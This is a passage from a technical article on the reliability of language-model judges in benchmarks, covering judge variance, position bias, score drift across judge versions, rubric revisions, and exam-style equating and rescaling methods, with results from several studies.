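| Question set | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed for 0.8 | Ceiling, all nine | Judges needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected questions | 0.929 | 1 | 0.746 | 2 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.918 | 1 | 0.792 | 2 |
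| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.829 | 3 | 0.706 | 7 |
| MT-Bench | 0.798 | 5 | 0.600 | 25 |

The numbers of judges assume 30 questions and three scores per response. A conventional threshold for reliability is 0.8, which a single current judge can reach on three of the four sets, given enough questions. The estimate for MT-Bench falls just short, but its 95% interval runs from 0.68 to 0.87, so the true value may meet the threshold.

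These ceilings also depend on how much the systems differ. The 42 systems range from 2024 models to current ones, which makes var(s) large. Among ten frontier models, differences between systems accounted for only 2.8% of the variance in MT-Bench scores. Anand estimates that one judge would misorder two neighbouring systems in the top ten 45% to 49% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

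Published margins of error often leave out variation between judges, because the usual method resamples the items but keeps the judge fixed. In the analysis with all nine judges, this method gave intervals that were 1.3 to 2.8 times too narrow.

Averaging several judges divides the system-by-judge variance, var(sj), by the number of judges, as the theory predicts, but the formula assumes that the judges' leanings are independent. In a separate test with five open-weight judges, models from different families disagreed 2.17 times as much as models from the same family, so a panel from one developer reduces the variance less than its size suggests. Excluding judges from the same family as the system being scored isn't enough either, because self-preference explained less than 5% of the system-by-judge variance.

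The analysis doesn't count a bias shared by all the judges as error. On the public benchmarks, response length explained 13% to 17% of the variance between systems. If every judge rewards long answers, the analysis treats the resulting score gaps as true differences between systems, and reliability goes up. On a set of news summaries, Anand increased the panel from one judge to nine and the number of articles from 10 to 50. Reliability rose from 0.71 to 0.96, but agreement with the experts' ranking (Kendall's tau) rose only from 0.60 to 0.71.

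### Whether the ceilings apply to per-item rubrics

Anand used one general rubric for every question, so the measured ceilings may not apply to per-item rubrics. More specific guidance might make judges agree more. When the judges used MT-Bench's own instructions, its 1–10 scale, and its reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding, the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798 on matched data. Because all three changed at once, it isn't clear which helped. But in a small trial with five systems and one judge, a checklist separated the systems only about a quarter as well as the general rubric.

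*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) provides the most encouraging evidence for question-specific rubrics. GPT-5.6 Sol extracted scoring guidance for 24 open-ended questions from published Taiwanese entrance exams, and six cheaper model configurations graded the answers. Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variance in scores, judge severity explained 0.2%, and disagreement about particular answers explained 4.3%.

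The 95.6% includes differences between easy and hard questions, which don't help to rank systems, so it doesn't translate into a ceiling for systems. The judges' agreement also depended on having the official answer. When Lin removed the criteria from 12 of the questions but kept the official answer, agreement hardly changed (from 0.880 to 0.888, where 1 is perfect). When the official answer was removed too, agreement fell to 0.628. Generated rubrics often leave out the expected value, as the study of financial research tasks showed, so judges using them may agree less than Lin's did.

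### Asking which response is better

In pairwise judging, the judge sees two responses to the same item and picks the better one. Anand had four judges compare 12 systems against GPT-4o mini, an older model, on 24 questions, and showed them each pair in both orders. The ceiling rose to 0.986, with a 95% interval from 0.934 to 1.000, and stayed above 0.95 without the oldest models. Judges apparently agree much more on which response is better than on how many points each deserves.

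A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first. That is more than the median improvement in 53 published win-rate comparisons, which was 7.0 points. The effect varied between systems and reached 25 points for one of them, so it doesn't cancel out when systems are compared. Evaluators can deal with the bias by showing the judge each pair in both orders and averaging the results.

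Like the Borda count, win rates also ignore the size of each win. They need many items, because one win or loss carries little information. With 500 items, one judge and both orders, the smallest detectable difference was 10.1 points. As Katoch and colleagues point out, a comparison can't show that both responses are bad, so a win rate doesn't support a claim about absolute quality.

### The model that writes the rubrics

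A benchmark with generated rubrics has another source of error that behaves like the judge. A rubric writer may consistently produce criteria that suit some systems better than others. Write var(sg) for this system-by-generator variance and n_g for the number of rubric-writing models whose rubrics the evaluator averages. The error variance then has another term:

var(si)/n_i + var(sj)/n_j + var(sg)/n_g

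With one judge and one generator, reliability can't exceed

var(s) / (var(s) + var(sj) + var(sg))

If var(sg) is also 0.001 in the example above, the ceiling falls from 0.80 to 0.67. Unlimited judges would raise it only to 0.80, because they would all apply rubrics from the same generator.

Regenerating the rubrics with the same model doesn't reduce var(sg), because that model's consistent preferences remain. In the coding study, patches that resembled the reference patch scored higher, which may be an example of such a preference. To measure var(sg), an evaluator would have several models write rubrics for the same items, then score every system under each set. Anand's data can't be used to estimate it, because the general rubric was the same throughout.

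### Why internal consistency can't isolate the judge

Hiring more judges costs money, so evaluators may prefer a reliability statistic that they can compute from one judge's verdicts. A common one is the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, KR-20, which measures whether the criteria tend to rank responses the same way:

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) · (1 − Σ p(1 − p) / v)

K is the number of criteria, p is the share of responses that pass a criterion, and v is the variance of the responses' total scores. If responses that pass one criterion tend to pass the others, total scores vary more and the coefficient rises.

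*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) tests whether KR-20 measures the judge. Zhu constructed short answers to science questions, each with its own checklist of ten statements, so that the correct verdicts were known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers and gave usable verdicts on 180 of them. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones.

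The coefficient of 0.52 can be calculated from the correct totals, without any judge. The answers contained about 55% of the statements, so the sum of p(1 − p) over ten criteria is about 2.48. The correct totals had a variance of about 4.67, so the coefficient is 10/9 × (1 − 2.48/4.67), or 0.52.

Zhu's simulations held the judge's error rate at 4.72% and moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 by changing only how much the answers varied in quality. Scattered judging errors lower KR-20, but being too generous to the same answer on many criteria raises it, because the errors look like a real difference in quality. With one judge and one prompt, the verdicts alone can't show whether an answer is better or the judge was too generous to it.

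Other reliability ratios also depend on the spread of the responses. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) vary the wording of the judge's prompt, which does reveal something about the judge. But they also set 0.7 as the lowest acceptable reliability and attribute lower values to basic limitations of the model. Zhu objects that the same judge could fall below 0.7 simply because the responses were close in quality.

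On Lin's exam questions without a published rubric, the judges' agreement coefficient was only 0.466, compared with 0.944 or more on the rest. The coefficient was low because the answers all got nearly the same mark. The judges' scores for the same answer differed by 0.080 on average, slightly less than the 0.085 to 0.092 on questions with detailed rubrics.

To learn about the judge, an evaluator has to vary the judge or its instructions, or compare its verdicts with known correct ones. In Zhu's test, this comparison showed that Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 10.4% of the statements that were absent but failed only 0.1% of those present. These errors raised the average score by 4.6 points out of 100. Five of the 130 checklist statements accounted for 25 of the 85 mistakes, so an evaluator could start by rewriting those five.

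## How scores drift when the judge or rubric changes

A judge's severity cancels out of a comparison only if the same judge scores both sides, and comparisons over time often break this condition. Suppose a system scored 0.55 in spring and its successor scored 0.60 in autumn on the same items, but the evaluator replaced the judge in between. Leaving aside random error and favouritism, the measured change is

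(q₂ − q₁) + (c₂ − c₁)

where q₂ − q₁ is the real improvement and c₂ − c₁ is the difference in severity between the two judges. The scores alone can't show how much of the five points comes from each.

A benchmark's judge can change because its developer retires the model or updates the version behind an online service without announcing it. Related benchmarks may also use different judges from the start. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a study of errors in medical answers, used GPT-4.1 to grade HealthBench and GPT-5.4 to grade HealthBench Professional, as the original evaluations did.

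A newer judge isn't reliably more accurate either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested four successive releases of MiniMax M2 on three sets of paired responses. None of the nine comparisons between consecutive releases showed a statistically significant change in accuracy.

### Regrading saved responses

An evaluator can isolate the judge's effect by having two judges score the same saved responses. Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026) did this in *Benchmark Factory* with benchmarks for coding agents at Meta. The tasks come from changes the company's programmers had already made, and a language model grades each agent's patch against the programmers' own. On two benchmarks, with 105 and 150 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored the agents about 11.5 points higher than GPT-5.5 did, but both ranked them in the same order.

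That is a large shift compared with the effects such benchmarks are meant to detect. On five other benchmarks from the same project, running Claude Opus 4.7 at high rather than low reasoning effort raised its average mark by only 2.0 points out of 100.

Those five benchmarks also turn each mark into a pass or fail, three of them at a threshold of 75. If a new grader added 11.5 points to every mark, a patch that used to get 64 would pass at that threshold. An agent with many patches just below the threshold would gain more than one with few, so even a uniform shift in marks can change the gaps between agents' pass rates. Shahidi and colleagues therefore freeze the grader along with the benchmark, and they advise setting the thresholds again if the grader changes.

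A new judge can shift some systems' scores more than others'. *Judging the Judges* (2026) regraded seven systems' answers to 3,931 HealthBench prompts, replacing GPT-4o mini with GLM-5.3-Flash. Every score fell, by between 0.7 and 5.1 points. The largest drops were for systems trained on rewards from GPT judges. A system trained with GPT-4o as its judge went from leading one trained with a Qwen judge by 2.6 points to trailing it by 0.5.

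### Origin, order and resolution

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, separate three things that can change when a new version of a judge replaces an old one. They write the score that a judge gives to response x as

s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b)

Here z(x) lists the judge's assessments of the response on qualities such as soundness and novelty, and w gives each quality a weight. The function g turns the sum of the weighted total and an offset b into the reported score.

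If only b changes, all the totals rise or fall by the same amount and the responses keep their order. If some weights change relative to others, the order changes. If g becomes almost flat, the judge gives nearly the same score to responses that it assesses differently.

Calibration means finding a function h that converts old scores into new ones. It works for a moved origin because the evaluator can undo the old g, correct the offset and apply the new g:

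h(s) = g_new(g_old⁻¹(s) − b_old + b_new)

No function h can convert the old scores into the new ones when the ranking changes. Suppose one proposal gets 6 for soundness and 2 for novelty, and another gets 3 and 5. A judge that weights the two qualities equally gives both proposals a total of 8. If the next version counts soundness twice, the totals become 14 and 11, so h would have to convert 8 into both 14 and 11.

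When the new judge's scores distinguish fewer responses than the old judge's did, a function h that converts old scores to new ones is easy to find but useless. If the new judge gives every response a 6, h converts every old score to 6, and the converted scores no longer show which responses were better.

### Three pairs of judge versions

Zhang and Yang tested which of these changes occur in practice. They assembled 348 research proposals based on machine-learning conference submissions, with ratings from human reviewers. Old and new versions of three open-weight models then gave each proposal one overall score. The proposals, instructions and model files were all fixed, so any systematic difference in scores had to come from the change of version.

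The table shows results for 220 proposals, or 300 for Mistral. Order agreement is Kendall's tau.

| Versions | Average shift, in standard deviations | Order agreement between versions | Order agreement when one version scores twice (old, new) | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 0.61 | 0.70, 0.68 | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter (not significant) | 0.51 | 0.70, 0.82 | 26% |
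| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 0.18 | 0.34, 0.76 | 86% |

The change with Qwen comes closest to a constant shift in scores. A straight-line conversion fitted on 40 or 80 proposals typically removed about four-fifths of the average gap on the remaining proposals. It reduced the spread of the individual gaps by less than 8%, but much of that spread was random, since the gaps had a reliability of only 0.25. The choice of proposals for the fit also mattered. A conversion fitted on 24 specially chosen test proposals overshot and left a slightly larger gap than before.

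Gemma's average shift was small because large shifts in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. The new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the proposals that reviewers had rated lowest and 0.43 more lenient on those they had rated highest. Simple stretching of the scale could produce this pattern but explains little of the spread in the gaps, because a conversion that could stretch as well as shift scores again removed less than 8% of it. The gaps had a reliability of 0.81 here, so most of the remaining spread was real.

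The new Gemma's scores also agreed best with the reviewers' soundness ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five models. An evaluator would have good reason to switch to it, but couldn't convert the old scores to its scale.

The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Anyone who looked only at the average would conclude that it had become more lenient. Its agreement with itself was fairly high, mostly because it kept repeating one number. It failed only at converting its assessments into scores. It still wrote a specific justification for each proposal, and its lists of defects separated flawed proposals from sound ones better than the old version's did.

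That failure depended on the prompt and the task. Paraphrasing the instructions raised the standard deviation of the new Mistral's scores from 0.31 to 0.53, compared with 0.94 for the old version. On 48 pieces of code, half with a planted bug, the new version gave a normal range of scores. A rubric of separate criteria might have avoided the problem by not asking for an overall number, but Zhang and Yang didn't test one. With pass-or-fail criteria, the equivalent failure would be a judge that passes nearly everything.

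They also tested two pairs of commercial models. GPT-5.5 was 0.73 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the 220 proposals, while DeepSeek's v4-pro was 0.42 more lenient than its less capable v4-flash on 48 test proposals. A newer or stronger judge therefore isn't necessarily stricter. With a pass mark of 6, the two GPT versions disagreed on 33% of the proposals, and calibration cut this to 19%.

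Zhang and Yang propose checking every new judge on a few dozen test responses from the same field before using it:

- If more than half of its scores are the same number, or it barely separates good responses from flawed ones, don't use it.
- If the two versions agree on the order less than each agrees with itself, rescore everything with the new judge or keep the old one.
- If only the origin has moved and more than 10% of pass-or-fail decisions change, calibrate.

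They set these thresholds after seeing much of their data, so the rule needs more testing. Taken literally, the rule would also exclude all three pairs in the table and the GPT pair from calibration, although they treat Qwen and GPT as suitable for it. It may be rare for the scores' zero point to move without their order also changing.

### Which claims survive a new judge

Suppose an evaluator switches to a new judge and uses it to score all the current systems. Whether earlier conclusions still hold depends on the kind of change:

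| | Level | Difference between systems | Ranking | Change since an earlier date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved origin | Only after calibration | Yes, if all scores shift equally | Yes | Only after calibration |
| Changed order | No | No | Not guaranteed | Only if the new judge rescores the old responses |
| Lost resolution | No | No | No | No |

A new judge may order individual responses differently but still rank the systems the same way. Most of the differences average out unless the new judge gives more weight to a quality that one system's responses show more often.

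An evaluator can avoid these problems by keeping the old judge, if it is still available. But even a fixed judge isn't equally accurate on all responses. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that judges trained on strong models' responses became less accurate when they graded weaker models' responses. If a judge makes errors at different rates on last year's responses and this year's, some of the measured change comes from the judge.

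### Did the system change or the judge?

Companies that monitor a product continuously face the same ambiguity when its scores fall, because either the product or the judge may have changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) resolves it with anchors, a fixed set of responses that people have already rated. The current judge rescores one anchor at regular intervals. The anchors and their human ratings never change, so a lasting shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings must come from the judge.

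Li tests for such a shift with a running bet against the claim that nothing has changed. The stake starts at 1, and each rescored anchor multiplies it by

1 + λ(g₀ − g)

Here g is the rescaled gap between the judge's rating and the human one, g₀ is the average gap at the start, and λ is the size of the bet, which depends only on earlier anchors. The stake in this bet grows if the judge becomes stricter, and the stake in a second bet with the opposite sign grows if it becomes more lenient. If nothing has changed, the factor averages 1, and the chance that a stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. Five kinds of rating and two directions make ten bets, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%, however long the monitoring lasts.

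A separate test checks for falling scores on the product's new responses. If only this test raises an alarm, the change is attributed to the system. If the anchor test raises an alarm first, or within a set number of responses after the other test's alarm (300 in the results below), the change is attributed to the judge.

Li simulated streams of 1,200 chatbot responses or summaries, introduced any change after the first 300, and rescored one of 200 anchors after every fifth response. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge raised most average ratings by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Keeping Gemini 3.1 Pro but giving it stricter instructions lowered most ratings by 0.04 to 0.23.

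| What changed | Correct verdicts, chatbot responses | Correct verdicts, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's version | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Judge's instructions | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| System got worse | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| Nothing | 58 of 60 | 58 of 60 |

In half of the runs with new instructions, the system also got worse. The method counts "judge" as the right answer in those runs, so the company wouldn't learn from it that its product needs attention too. The test with the new judge version was also easier than it looks because, as Li notes, that judge was more lenient and so couldn't trigger an alarm about falling scores.

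The usual alternative is to run an ordinary significance test on recent anchors every time a new score arrives. Because each test is another chance to cross the 5% threshold, this method raised a false alarm in 75% of the chatbot streams where nothing had changed.

The method needs a lot of anchor data. On the chatbot responses, it typically took 498 responses after the switch to detect the new version. With only 50 anchors and one rescoring per 20 responses, it detected the switch in 7% of runs. Because it tracks average gaps, it could also miss a change like Gemma's, where stricter scores for weak work and more lenient scores for strong work largely cancel out.

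### Rubrics that change after people see the outputs

The human ratings on anchors can also go out of date, because people's standards change. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed this when nine professionals used a tool to write criteria and grade a model's outputs. The participants needed criteria to grade, but grading led them to revise the criteria, and some went back and changed earlier grades. The researchers called this criteria drift. Some criteria depended on the particular outputs people had seen, so nobody could have written them all in advance.

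Later papers disagree on how to treat such revisions. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) asks whether people and language models are improving their criteria or just fitting them to the outputs in front of them. *RubricCraft* (2026) deliberately tests each rubric against actual attempts at the task and repairs it. That should catch mistakes a writer can't foresee, but scores from before and after the repair come from different rubrics.

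Changing a rubric can make new scores incomparable with old ones, even when the change is a clear improvement. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench consultations to Japan, with physicians reviewing every criterion. In one case about chest pain, a criterion in the translated original required Brazilian emergency numbers. All 54 responses failed it, but 48 passed once it required Japan's number, 119. Over a third of the problems the team corrected were unrelated to Japan. For example, one original rubric both awarded seven points and deducted ten for stopping the same medication.

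For the 44 consultations where the conversation hadn't changed, the team graded the same responses under both the translated and the adapted rubrics. Verdicts changed on 17.7% of the reworded criteria and on 7.3% of the identically worded ones, where only the judge's inconsistency could explain the change.

Across all 79 consultations, the average score of 18 systems rose by only 2.7 points, and the two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.82. Some gaps between systems changed much more. For example, Claude Opus 5.5's lead over Weblab-MedLLM, a model with extra training on Japanese medical texts, grew from 1.8 points under the translation to 10.3 under the adapted version. Part of that change comes from the 35 conversations that the team also adapted.

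Other revisions mostly affect the overall level of scores rather than the gaps between systems. When Dixit and Hosseini split the combined criteria in HealthBench Professional, none of the 15 pairwise gaps between their six systems changed significantly.

A rubric can also become outdated without any edits. Hisada and colleagues mention criteria that depend on Japan's 2025 guidelines for high blood pressure and its 2026 vaccination policy. When such guidance changes, an unrevised rubric starts to penalise correct advice, so its scores no longer mean the same thing even though the judge and the wording haven't changed.

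### Criteria that every system meets

As systems improve, more of them meet the same criteria, so those criteria no longer distinguish between them. The score is still a correct count of requirements met, but rankings near the top depend on the few criteria that some systems still miss. Progress also appears to slow because, under the Rasch model, the same gain in ability adds fewer points once a system meets most of the criteria.

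One remedy is to replace these criteria. *RARE* (2026), a training method, finds criteria on which every response to a question got full marks. A language model then compares the responses and writes new criteria about how they differ, each worth the same points as the one it replaces. The rubric can then separate responses again, but the scale has changed. Suppose a response meets nine of ten equally weighted criteria, and the evaluator replaces five that every system meets. If the same response meets two of the five new ones, its score drops from 0.9 to 0.6. Chen and colleagues warn in their survey that gains measured while rubrics keep changing may reflect the new standard instead of better systems.

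Adding criteria without rewording the old ones keeps more of the earlier scores comparable. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, expanded a rubric for emotional-support conversations from seven dimensions to eleven this way, then rescored the original conversations with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. On knowing when not to give advice, GPT-5 scored 2.53 points lower than GPT-4.1 on a ten-point scale, close to the 2.44-point gap under the earlier rubric. Readers can compare scores on a single dimension before and after such a revision, but not overall averages, because each added dimension changes the average.

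## Ways to tie scores to a fixed scale

Scores from before and after a change of judge or rubric can be compared only if something else stays the same. What can be kept the same depends on which scales need linking.

Regrading saved responses with the same rubrics can keep a benchmark's scale steady when the judge changes, but it can't give different items a common unit, because each response answers only one item. An answer about chest pain would fail nearly every criterion for a question about tax, and that failure wouldn't show how a point on one item compares with a point on the other.

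### Equating exam forms

Exam boards face a similar problem because they write new questions for each test date, and some sets of questions (called forms) turn out easier than others. Kolen (1988), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Traditional Equating Methodology*, gives the example of a 40-question test whose average rises from 27 one year to 30 the next. The students may be better, the new form may be easier, or both may be true. Rescaling each year's results to the same average doesn't help, because it would erase any real improvement along with the difference in difficulty.

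Equating converts scores on one form to the scale of another, so that it no longer matters which form a student took. In the simplest design, the same students take both forms. If they average 72 out of 100 on form 1 and 77 on form 2, form 2 is five points easier. Regrading saved responses follows this design, with judges in place of forms and responses in place of students. An evaluator can also run the same systems on two editions of a benchmark. Exam boards have to vary the order of the forms because students tire or improve with practice, but language models do neither, as *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) points out.

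If different students take each form, the forms need some questions in common. In Kolen's example, group A averages 72 on form 1 and group B averages 77 on form 2. On 20 shared questions, A gets 65% right and B gets 75%. B leads by ten points on these questions but only five overall, which suggests that form 2 is about five points harder. The same reasoning works for a benchmark that replaces most of its items each year, if it keeps some old items with their original rubrics and judge.

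Kolen warns that this arithmetic is greatly oversimplified and that a proper method could even reverse the conclusion. The result depends on assumptions about how each group would have done on the form it didn't take. *Linear equating models for the common-item nonequivalent-populations design* (Kolen and Brennan, 1987) compares two standard methods and shows that the Levine method gives more weight to the difference between the groups than the Tucker method does. If last year's systems are still available, an evaluator can avoid choosing between the methods by running those systems on the new edition.

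The shared questions also have to be representative of the whole test. Suppose a test has two types of question in equal numbers. Group A gets 70% of the first type and 80% of the second, while group B gets 80% and 70%, so both groups average 75%. If three-quarters of the shared questions are of the first type, A averages 72.5% on them and B averages 77.5%, and B wrongly appears stronger. The same error would occur on a benchmark if the evaluator kept mostly factual questions and replaced the ones that ask for long reports.

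Equating adjusts for differences in difficulty but not in content. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) uses "equating" for alternate forms of one test and "linking" for distinct tests. Two editions of a benchmark can be alternate forms if their tasks follow the same specification. Careful rubric writing can't turn a question about chest pain and a question about tax into alternate forms.

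### A worked conversion

Suppose an evaluator keeps a set of anchor responses, and the old and new judges both score them. The anchors average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.20 under the old judge, and 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.16 under the new one. Linear equating matches the averages and the standard deviations, so a new score x converts to

0.60 + (0.20/0.16) · (x − 0.50)

A system that scores 0.58 with the new judge is 0.08, or half a standard deviation, above the anchors' average. Half a standard deviation on the old scale is 0.10, and adding that to the anchors' old average of 0.60 gives a converted score of 0.70. If the system's predecessor scored 0.65 with the old judge, the new system's raw score is 0.07 lower than that, but its converted score is 0.05 higher.

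Matching only the averages would add 0.10 to every score, so 0.58 would become 0.68. It would also leave a four-point lead between two systems unchanged, while the linear conversion widens it to five points.

Because the conversion is a straight line, the evaluator can apply it directly to a benchmark average. But the anchors then need to cover all kinds of items and a realistic range of quality. Zhang and Yang got a slope of 2.5 for one change of judge because the old judge had scored all their anchors within a two-point range, which gave almost no information about the slope.

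The line also converts some high scores to values above the maximum of 1. In the example, this happens to any new score above 0.82. A third method, equipercentile equating, avoids this by converting each new score to the old score with the same percentile rank, but it requires estimating a whole curve, which takes more anchors.

Random error can distort the slope too. Suppose the anchors' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.15 under both judges, and the old judge adds random error of 0.13 and the new one adds 0.06. The observed standard deviations are then about 0.20 and 0.16, as in the example, even though a point represents the same difference in quality under both judges. The right conversion would be 0.68, not 0.70. Averaging several scores per anchor from each judge removes most of this distortion.

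### Correcting judges with human-marked essays

Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli tested such corrections in *LLM Judges as Raters*, published in August 2026. Twelve language models marked 2,377 student essays, nearly always three times each. The essays included 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which awards up to 200 points for each of five skills. The other 1,400 were in English.

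On the Brazilian essays, the most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human marks, and the strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below. The gap between them was 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. On the English essays, the judges' averages differed by 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%.

The usual check on a judge, its correlation with human marks, would have missed this, because a correlation doesn't change when a judge takes the same number of points off every essay. On the Brazilian essays, all twelve judges' correlations with the human marks were between 0.47 and 0.56.

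The study also compared five pairs of older and newer judges. All five shifts were larger than chance could explain:

| Change of judge | Shift in average mark |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The direction of the shift changed even between successive versions of Sonnet, so an evaluator can't predict the next shift from the last one. All the judges ran on one hosting platform, whose software may have caused some of each shift.

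Sunkavalli then corrected the judges' scores using essays with known human marks, and tested the corrections on other essays. The table gives the typical error on a single Brazilian essay, averaged over the judges.

| Correction | Anchor essays | Typical error in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 191 |
| Add a constant | 10 | 167 |
| Add a constant | 30 | 162 |
| Add a constant | 100 | 160 |
| Linear equating | 100 | 154 |
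| Equipercentile equating | 100 | 178 |

Thirty anchor essays worked almost as well as 100. The difference between adding a constant and linear equating was too small to be reliable, and the equipercentile curve overfitted the anchors. The study's registered plan didn't include these tests, so their results are less certain than the severity measurements.

An error of 160 points is still large, because a constant can't correct a judge that ranks the essays differently from the human markers. An error that size can change the result for a student near the pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed essays in 56% of all cases. Correction with 100 anchors reduced this to 10%, but another 16% wrongly passed.

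A correction that is too crude for one student's score can be good enough for a benchmark average, because disagreements about particular essays mostly cancel. Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5 did. Correcting each model's scores with 100 anchors removed this false decline almost exactly on average, and a single correction would usually land within 13 points of the true value. On a scale from 0 to 1, 13 points is 0.013, which is still larger than the gap between some adjacently ranked systems.

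An evaluator also needs to notice when the judge has changed. Sunkavalli had both versions of the judge mark the same 20 essays and tested whether the average difference between their marks was zero. The test caught each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time and gave a false alarm in about 5% of cases where nothing had changed. Detecting the 19-point shift took about 100 essays, because the differences between two versions' marks had a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points, which makes the average over 20 essays uncertain by 10 to 23 points.

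One of the study's planned tests examined whether correcting for severity changes the ranking of judges by how well they agree with human markers, and it found no reliable reversals. The correction made 16 pairs of judges swap places, but the largest swap was 0.029 on the agreement scale, and chance alone could produce swaps of up to 0.107. The result therefore doesn't rule out smaller effects on the choice of judge. The test didn't rank students or AI systems, so it gives no evidence about whether a leaderboard of systems would keep its order.

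### Shared wording without a shared scale

An evaluator could try to link different items by using the same language in every rubric, such as the same dimensions or the same definition of "critically important". Scientific peer review is a large test of this idea, because reviewers in every field fill in the same form.

*Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compares acceptance rates across topics for papers with the same average score, using 50,289 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, between 2021 and 2026. At an average score of about 5.0, the conference accepted 52.6% of papers in the five most favoured topics and 6.6% in the five least favoured.

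Those figures exaggerate the typical difference. With 55 topics, and only about 80 papers in each of the highest and lowest, chance alone would produce a gap of roughly 18 points between the top five and the bottom five. The figures also combine six years in which the score needed for acceptance changed. In 2026 alone, the median gap between two topics at the same score was 6.2 points. Topic still helped predict acceptance after the researchers accounted for score and year.

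A 5 doesn't lead to the same decision in every topic, but acceptance isn't a measure of quality. Reviewers in one field may mark more strictly, or the area chairs who make the decisions may learn something from the written reviews that isn't in the score. Xu and colleagues can't tell which, but they conclude that a common rubric still needs empirical equating, for example through anchor papers that reviewers from several fields all score.

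Per-item rubrics have even less in common than these review forms, because both their criteria and their users differ. If two generated rubrics each give ten points to a criterion that the language model labeled "critically important", someone would still have to check that the two criteria are equally important.

### Reference levels on every item

A more direct way to link items is to place the same two reference levels on each of them. The evaluator scores a baseline response, perhaps from an old or small model, and an expert's response, and then expresses every system's score as a share of the distance between them:

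r = (s − L) / (E − L)

Here s is the system's item score, L is the baseline's and E is the expert's. A system that matches the baseline gets 0, and one that matches the expert gets 1. Researchers have long reported results on Atari games this way, with random play as the baseline and a human player as the expert.

The formula removes any straight-line difference between rubrics. If a new rubric turns every score x on an item into a·x + b, the result is

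(a·s + b − a·L − b) / (a·E + b − a·L − b) = (s − L) / (E − L)

so both a and b disappear. In the earlier two-item example, a shorter rubric for item 2 reversed the order of systems A and B. With invented reference levels, the reversal goes away:

| | Baseline | Expert | System A | System B | A rescaled | B rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
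| Item 2, long rubric | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Item 2, short rubric | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

A now averages 0.525 and B 0.45, whichever rubric the language model wrote for item 2. If a rubric leaves out the one criterion that separates A from B, the formula can't recover the difference, because the verdicts don't contain it.

The common unit is also a convention. The formula treats the step from baseline to expert as equally large on every item, even if the expert's advice might save a life on one and only reads better on another. Raw averages make a similar assumption about criteria, though nobody chose it deliberately. Here the assumption is explicit, and readers can look at the reference responses to decide whether they accept it.

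Rescaled scores are unreliable when the expert's score is close to or below the baseline's, because the denominator is the difference between the two. Suppose the baseline meets five of ten criteria on some item and the expert meets six. Meeting one more criterion then raises a system's rescaled score by 1.0, compared with 0.2 on item 1, so this item counts five times as much in the average. If the judge wrongly fails the expert on one criterion, the denominator is zero and the score is undefined. If the expert meets only four criteria, the denominator is negative, so better responses get lower scores, and a system that meets eight criteria gets −3.

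Expert answers can score low in practice. In the Chinese medical benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, physicians' answers to a sample of cases met 34% of the criteria, while the eleven AI systems averaged between 39.6% and 52.1% on the full set. If these averages applied to one item, with the weakest system as the baseline and the physicians' score as the reference level, the best system would score about −2.2. An answer that the rubric scores low is a poor reference level, even if the answer is good.

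An evaluator can make E steadier by averaging over several experts' responses to each item. The evaluator can also set a minimum gap between the baseline and expert scores and drop items that fall short. Dropping items changes what the benchmark covers, so the evaluator should list them.

It is tempting to add up the numerators and denominators over all items before dividing:

Σ(s − L) / Σ(E − L)

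This figure is much more stable because a small gap on one item hardly affects the total. However, L and E are the same for every system, so the figure ranks systems exactly as the ordinary average does. It gives readers a more meaningful level, such as "60% of the way from the baseline to the expert", but does not make the units equal.

### Scoring against one reference report

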